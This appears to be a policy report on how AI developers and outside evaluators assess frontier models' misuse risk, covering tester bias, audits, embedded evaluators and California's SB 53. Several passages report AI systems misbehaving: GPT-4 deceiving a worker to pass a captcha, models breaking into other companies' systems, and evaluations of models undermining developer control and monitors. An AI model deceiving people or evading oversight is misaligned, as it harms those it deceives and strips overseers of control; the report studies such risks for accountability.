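An invented example shows how much a tester's leaning could matter. Of 1,000 new models, 100 are over a dangerous threshold, so any one model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. A neutral tester misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. A tester inclined towards release gives models the benefit of the doubt, so it misses 60% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags only 1% of the safe ones.

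| | Neutral tester | Tester inclined to release |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Chance of danger if the tester reports "below the line" | 2.3% (20 of 875) | 6.3% (60 of 951) |
| Chance of danger if the tester reports "over the line" | 64% (80 of 125) | 82% (40 of 49) |

A reassuring report from the neutral tester lowers the estimated risk by more than three quarters. The same report from the tester inclined to reassure lowers it by little more than a third. An alarming report from the inclined tester is stronger evidence of risk than one from the neutral tester, because the inclined tester needs stronger evidence to raise the alarm.

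The difference grows as models improve. If half of all new models were over the line, a model rated "below the line" would still have a 17% chance of being dangerous with the neutral tester and a 38% chance with the inclined one. A company that had correctly called its models safe for years could therefore become much less reliable without changing its methods.

No outsider knows which column describes a real company. Measuring the error rates requires knowing which models really were dangerous, and nobody can safely find that out for biological weapons. Checking how the company ran and interpreted its tests would give a better estimate, but the published reports disclose too little for that, as AI Lab Watch complained.

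### Do alarming announcements advertise the product?

The calculation assumes that a company would rather not report danger, but some critics think the opposite. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because companies seeking enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls frightening stories in system cards "the best advertising money can't buy". Its main example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which described how the model got a human worker to solve a captcha by pretending to have poor eyesight. The card left out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a false name and a credit card, and helped when it lost track of the task.

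If a company values publicity more than a quick release, its finding that a model is "over the line" becomes weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a tester who wants attention misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. A model this tester flags has only a 31% chance of being dangerous, compared with 82% for one flagged by the tester who wants to release.

An outside body examined Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, so the model is a useful test of the critics' claim. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quotes Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, who called Anthropic's announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said many of his colleagues saw the model as more of the same. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said organisations rarely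 "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

The British government's AI Security Institute then published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

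The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. The model failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. A month later, the institute tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

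Anthropic's warning was therefore good publicity and also largely justified. But Anthropic had given the institute early access and could expect the institute to notice any exaggeration. This case is poor evidence that warnings are justified when nobody else can test them.

Anthropic's stock market filing is harder to interpret. If danger impresses investors, the filing was an obvious place to emphasise it, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing the danger down and trying to sound like a normal company. Companies also list risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence for either view.

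A company's warnings can be judged partly by how much they harm the company. A general statement that AI might kill everyone does the company little harm and may even help it. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock market listings within the same fortnight. Admitting to an embarrassing failure is more likely to do harm. In 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report on a TechCrunch discussion, the editor Sean O'Kane objects that the Hugging Face break-in did not look like packaged publicity, since it suggested that OpenAI was not fully in control of its models.

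Classifying a model as High or Critical also has drawbacks for a company, because it commits the company to safeguards that annoy customers and can delay a launch. The calculation should roughly hold for those decisions. The most convenient conclusion for a company is that its model is extraordinarily powerful and its safeguards are good enough, because the first claim advertises the product and the second allows its release. OpenAI's final announcement about Astra made both claims. The claim about Astra's power had already caused a delay for OpenAI, so readers have more reason to be sceptical of the claim about the safeguards.

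### What other industries do

Brundage and colleagues draw on the history of other industries, several of which accepted strict outside checks only after people had died. The United States began requiring approval for drugs before sale only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Aviation is the comparison people make most often, but there too the regulator has relied on a manufacturer to check its own work. Freedman and Hadfield write that if Boeing found a structural problem during testing, it would not be the only one deciding whether the plane could fly. Yet the American regulator had handed much of its certification work to Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some of its employees were supposed to represent the regulator,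 and in internal surveys 39% of them reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

The 96% figure counts parts without weighting them by their importance to safety, so it probably overstates how little the regulator did. The survey results are more relevant to AI. The employees surveyed had an official duty to put safety first, and many still felt pressure from the company that paid them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a weaker position because its members have no duty to an outside regulator and the company's leaders appoint them.

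Outside checks can fail too. Enron and Wirecard both had financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues attribute such failures partly to auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients.

Self-assessment can also work reasonably well with the right safeguards. Manufacturers in the European Union may declare that many of their own products meet safety rules, but they have to test against common standards, keep detailed records and accept legal responsibility if a product turns out to be unsafe. Regulators make spot checks and can order recalls, and an accredited outsider must review high-risk products. AI companies have adopted self-assessment more fully than the safeguards that make it trustworthy elsewhere.

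### What a frontier AI audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to have deep access to non-public information so that they can verify developers' safety and security claims and judge the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The experts would also ask whether the claims were demanding enough, since an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had kept a trivial promise.

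An audit would ideally cover the whole company. A test of one product can be accurate and still mislead, because the company may be using a more dangerous model internally or have switched off a safeguard for some users. For example, an auditor who tested only Anthropic's public product would have missed the gap in its classifiers for contractor traffic.

Because audits vary widely in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor's conclusion depends on trusting the company. The table includes their January 2026 forecasts and their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

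| Level | Length and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to key systems | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
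| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

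"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-2, an auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, look for signs that it had picked the favourable ones, and confirm that the audited model was the one customers were using. These checks would directly help in judging whether a model has crossed a misuse threshold, because a company's interest in releasing a model tends to produce errors such as selective testing. They would not settle whether a high score on a virology test predicts real danger, because auditors know no more about that than companies do.

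Money is not a serious obstacle at these prices. A $1 million audit would cost Anthropic less than 0.001% of the cash it reported. Qualified evaluators are scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment or might sell it, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. This gives them an interest in more auditing, just as companies have an interest in less. Readers can judge their argument without trusting their motives, but might discount their optimism about how soon the higher levels will be ready.

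### The case for testing inside the company

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) presents the developers' position that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. Much of this is convincing. The staff who trained a model know its quirks and can get more out of it than an outside assessor with three weeks of access. They can also test it during training, when a dangerous ability may first appear. If they had to wait for an outside report on every version, they would learn about dangers later.

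Companies should keep testing their own models because they have the expertise and can work quickly, but that doesn't mean they alone should judge the results. Investors expect an outside auditor even though a company's own bookkeepers know its accounts best. Similarly, an outside expert could review the most important decisions before release and a sample of the others afterwards, without slowing every training run.

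The Forum itself gives good reasons for outside assessment. It says that outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find mistakes in the procedure or discover that small changes to a prompt alter the result. Reviewers can also catch bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. The Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a threshold.

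Companies also have to protect hazardous information. Test questions about biological weapons, transcripts of a model answering them and descriptions of gaps in the safeguards could help an attacker, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Model weights are even more sensitive. The Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they had shown that they could protect it.

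This justifies keeping much from the public and strictly limiting who sees the rest. It also makes a check more important, since people who can't examine the evidence need someone they trust to do it for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, with different people seeing different parts of the material. But if the company alone decides the minimum an auditor needs to see, it can still withhold the evidence that matters.

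A catastrophe could ruin the company that released the model, which gives it some reason to be careful. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, and a biological attack could do far more damage than that to people who had no say in the release. A developer may also see little benefit in holding back a model if it expects a competitor to release a similar one anyway.

The hardest objection to answer is that outside assessors may not be independent. They rely on developers for access and sometimes for payment, so an organisation that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and limit how much an audit firm earns from any one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers to audit. Insurers,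 a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay for audits instead, but Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which arrangement works best.

The objection is a good argument for changing who pays and for not treating an auditor's approval as proof, but neither it nor the other replies justify having no check. In the invented example, the tester inclined to release cleared 951 models, of which 60 (6.3%) were dangerous. If a neutral outsider then tested those 951 and made independent mistakes, only 1.4% of the models that passed both tests would be dangerous, though there would be about 45 more false alarms. Even an outsider with the same bias as the company would reduce the share to 3.9%, provided that the two made different mistakes. An outsider who only reread the company's own results would repeat many of its mistakes, and the share would stay close to 6.3%.

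## What can outside evaluators actually check?

Outsiders can test a model, review the reasoning behind a company's conclusion, or audit whether staff followed the company's own procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders do a fair amount of testing and some reviewing, but very little auditing. In autumn 2026 both companies agreed to have evaluators work inside their offices, but most of that access concerns misalignment, so outsiders learn less about misuse from it than the announcements might suggest.

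| Activity | What it can establish | Access it needs | What the companies give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Roughly what the model can do, and how well its safeguards resist attack | The model before release, ideally also without refusal training, and enough time | Early versions, sometimes with fewer safeguards, often for only a few days |
| Reviewing the reasoning | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Unpublished results, transcripts and the full argument | Occasional reviews, with some of the evidence kept from the public |
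| Auditing procedures | Whether staff did what the company promised | Logs, internal records and staff who can speak freely | A roughly yearly review at Anthropic, and parts of the new arrangements |

### How much access testers get

A tester's results depend on what the company lets the tester do with the model, what it reveals about the model, and how much time it allows. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels. These differ from the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much an auditor still has to trust the company.

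| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as how likely the model was to choose each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Examine everything inside the model, and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

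The access levels correspond to phrases in the EU's code of practice, which asks companies to give outside testers "appropriate" access without defining the word. Confusingly, Charnock and colleagues match the code's term "best practice" to the lowest level. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, seems to call for the highest level.

Deeper access mainly helps testers avoid missing a danger. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise refuses. A tester who asks 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing an answer, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A tester who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words might notice much sooner that it came close to answering.

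Outside testers have mostly had black-box access, the lowest level in the scheme above. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside organisations tested early versions of GPT-5. Those working on biology and cybersecurity tested the model with and without safeguards, and several others could read its reasoning, but all of this still counts as black-box access.

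Outside testers often have less time than they would like. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly act against their developers, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. That is enough time to run a prepared set of questions, but not to design a new test, investigate strange results and rerun it. A laboratory trial with novices would take far longer.

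Leaks are not the only risk for companies. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, secure rooms, and interfaces that let testers run deeper tests without receiving the weights.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the usual practice of testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened earlier in development. The criticism applies less to misuse by customers, who can attack only the versions a company offers. It still applies to misuse by thieves and employees, who might get hold of a model months before its release.

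### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio and OpenAI both ran the virology troubleshooting test on Astra. SecureBio measured 57.8%, and OpenAI measured 55.78% before adjusting for refusals. If they used the same 322 questions, the difference is six or seven answers, which could easily be normal variation between runs.

Such close agreement makes it unlikely that OpenAI misreported the score, badly mishandled the test or gave SecureBio a much weaker model. This check is useful because OpenAI did misconfigure some of Astra's health tests. But SecureBio also supplied the questions, so any faults in them affect both results. Both scores are also too low if neither organisation found the best way to prompt Astra.

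The agreement also can't show whether 31% was the right warning level, or whether OpenAI was right to put Astra below the Critical level in biology, a judgement it based on different tests. An outsider who repeats a company's test checks the measurement but not the company's interpretation of it.

A tester who uses a different method can reveal more. Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Astra's hacking ability, and Irregular's results were more reassuring than OpenAI's own.

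An outside evaluator with less time, computing power or knowledge of the model than the company's own testers will usually find less. An alarming finding made despite these limits deserves a lot of weight, much more than a clean result after a few days of testing.

OpenAI also asks individual specialists to try a model on their own scenarios. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, biology experts used a helpful-only version to work through complete scenarios, then rated how much it would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. They had to imagine what a novice would do with the advice.

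The public may not see everything that outside testers find. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to get the company's written approval before they publish, even if they find something damaging before a release, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, offers to pay all its testers, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some testers decline the money.

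### What changes when reviewers see unpublished evidence

Most outside evaluators can't repeat some of the more demanding experiments, so they review the company's work instead. To test whether an attacker could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI retrained the model itself and spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its methods and results. It then changed the retraining process in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

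This review dealt directly with misuse and happened early enough to improve the experiment. The reviewers had not run the experiment themselves, so they still had to trust that OpenAI had shown them everything relevant.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows more clearly what unpublished evidence can change, though it concerned misalignment rather than misuse. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

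METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review therefore supported Anthropic's conclusion but weakened part of the argument for it. This matters because a model's limitations no longer provide reassurance once the next model overcomes them. A similar review of biological risk might agree that the danger was low but find that the filters reduced it less than the company thought. Someone reading only the company's report would have trouble judging how much the filters had helped.

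Outside evaluators can't always publish the evidence they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

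Readers of such a report have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR doesn't sell models, but readers still can't check the reasoning. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion from it.

METR had already tried reviewing several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which unpublished facts could appear in the public one. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model.

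### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to assess the risk. The term "highly capable" concerns automated AI research, so crossing both weapons thresholds would not trigger the review requirement or Anthropic's promises to delay.

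The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap by requesting a review of any risk report. Anthropic also arranges reviews that its policy doesn't require, such as MCNAIR's review of the weapons decision on Claude Mythos 5.1. But an optional review is easiest to skip when the company is in a hurry or expects an unfavourable answer.

The reviewers' terms are otherwise fairly strong. They receive the full report, except for anything Anthropic is legally forbidden to share or must withhold to protect its legal rights. They assess the reasoning, the remaining risk and the redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They can publish any criticism of the report or of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

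The policy also bars organisations with a financial stake in Anthropic, and individual reviewers if they or their superiors have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic wants reviewers whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on continued work for AI companies. It acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, and calls its approach an experiment.

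Outside review usually comes too late to affect a model's release. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report, and customers are already using the public models it covers. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before the board sees the report, but even that would usually be too late.

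Anthropic's compliance review is separate and happens roughly once a year. It could show whether staff ran a test on time or sent the right documents to the board, but not whether the test was any good.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Amodei wanted them to report incidents, examine how the company trains its models, and verify that it follows its safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

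Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes the first arrangement. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people from METR now have employee-like access, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also emphasises.

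Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main terms |
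|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without payment, and a public report |
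| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of the terms of its access, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and the company's safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and say which ones OpenAI refused.

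OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that remain internal. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings. This gives directors information that the chief executive doesn't control, which they would need to overrule a decision.

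Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited the work. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Before publishing anything it learns by talking to employees, Apollo must confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can disclose that.

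These terms are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, which required written approval for publication. Readers learn more from an evaluator who can report that the company withheld something than from one who has to stay silent. Knowing this won't help them much if they need the missing evidence to judge the conclusion, as happened with METR's report on Anthropic's research.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

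OpenAI's programme did not meet Altman's commitment, at least in its first phase. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but he also concluded that the programme fell short of what Altman had promised. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different promise, made under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's.

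Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected to the narrow scopes and the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators discover what they have overlooked.

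OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". OpenAI and Transluce also plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

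Limited pilots are a sensible start if they lead to wider access, because OpenAI has to work out how to protect its secrets and evaluators have to learn where to look. But Altman promised employee-like access, and six weeks with selected tests is much less than that. An employee who noticed something odd could investigate it in another team's work, while Transluce would have to ask OpenAI first.

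### How much of the new access concerns misuse?

Very little of the outside assessment covers catastrophic misuse. OpenAI described its first assessments as focusing on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". None of the four organisations is tasked with checking whether Astra could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the filters on the public product would stop that person.

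Two months earlier, OpenAI had described a wider programme with four priority areas, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One was to have assessors with grey-box access test whether the company's safeguards survive jailbreaks and whether they prevent uplift in biology and cybersecurity. Another was to review safety cases, including whether teams followed the conditions in them. Those checks would be directly relevant to misuse, but they aren't among the main tasks of the first pilots.

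Amodei described a role for METR at Anthropic that is broad enough to include misuse, since the company's safety commitments cover weapons. However, METR's October review dealt with misalignment, and its November assessment dealt with automated research. SecureBio specialises in biological risk but has less access than METR.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the controls on what those agents may do, and model alignment. The focus on alignment is understandable after a summer in which models broke into other companies' systems. Embedding evaluators also suits risks that arise inside a company, because nobody can observe them from outside. The paper calls for continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

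Some important facts about misuse are visible only from inside the company. An embedded evaluator could count the tests a team ran and compare them with those it published. They could find out how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether anyone changed a warning level after seeing a score. At Anthropic, they might also have noticed the gap in the filters for contractor traffic.

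### Independence, authority and the dismissed researchers

Some critics think even generous access would not be enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally be considered unfit to audit it.

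Anthropic's policy partly addresses conflicts of interest by excluding reviewers with relatives, partners or housemates at the company. It doesn't exclude reviewers with friends or former partners there, and because the field is small, excluding them too might leave few qualified people. Anthropic also wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a critical report, though it would get bad publicity for doing so. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written from the evaluators' side, warns that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about development.

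Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, said Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, EconoTimes reported. Six people can examine only a small part of a frontier developer's work, and others would find it hard to confirm a finding that depends on the evaluators' private impressions.

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where the problems are, so OpenAI's dismissal of researchers became part of the debate over self-policing. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the company's latest firings exposed the risks of that approach. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and wrote as their advocate, so the article isn't enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed these people. A company may have a legitimate reason that it can't discuss publicly. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking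 up if they believe it was a punishment.

Employees need to know they can raise a concern safely. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report possible breaches of its policy, lets them report anonymously, and sends at least one board member any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. An embedded evaluator could give employees another way to report a problem. But Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone there who isn't on an approved list, so employees who aren't on the list could not report to Apollo confidentially.

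## What do laws and governments add to the companies' own promises?

Laws mainly let public authorities enforce the promises in a company's safety framework. California and the European Union already require the largest developers to assess and report on catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. But companies still set most of their own thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements, though it has also used export controls to make a company withdraw two models.

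| Regime | Must a company assess misuse capabilities? | Must it publish? | Does an outsider check? | What can follow a breach or false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Yes, against its own thresholds | Its framework, and a summary of results with each new model | Not required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Not required | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
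| Illinois, mostly from January 2028 | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | A yearly compliance audit | Same as New York |
| European Union, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Summaries where needed, with fuller reports for the regulator | Expected under the code of practice, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sale |
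| White House order and Accord, 2026 | Voluntary | No known duty | Government access and outside auditors, by agreement | No fixed penalty |

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such a company to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside assessors.

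When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how involved outside evaluators were. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets.

The law does not set any tests, thresholds or minimum safeguards. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators can comply by describing that practice accurately. A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

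A false statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This protects a company that honestly misreads an ambiguous test, but it also means the Attorney General will usually need internal records to prove a violation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers step-by-step help with making such a weapon, but it may not cover the same kind of help given to a human hacker, however much damage the attack does.

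California's AI safety law gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but few events qualify. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack of summer 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047.

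### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. This was the first model OpenAI rated High for cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

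OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it judged that this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

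The dispute shows that enforcing promises companies write themselves gives them a reason to be vague, because it is harder to prove a breach of a loosely worded framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 set a low minimum standard because a company need only follow "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report the company to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside it if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them for this or use a contract to silence them.

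Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to each employee who files one, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. In court, an employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

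*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of eligible employees and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Suppose an engineer outside that group notices that the company has switched off a weapons filter for some users. If the company's framework promised to run the filter, the engineer could report a violation of law, and California's general whistleblower law would protect them. If the framework made no such promise, the engineer would be reporting a danger but not a violation of law, and SB 53's special protection would not apply. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press.

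The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions of its own, while Illinois protects largely the same employees as California.

### New York and Illinois

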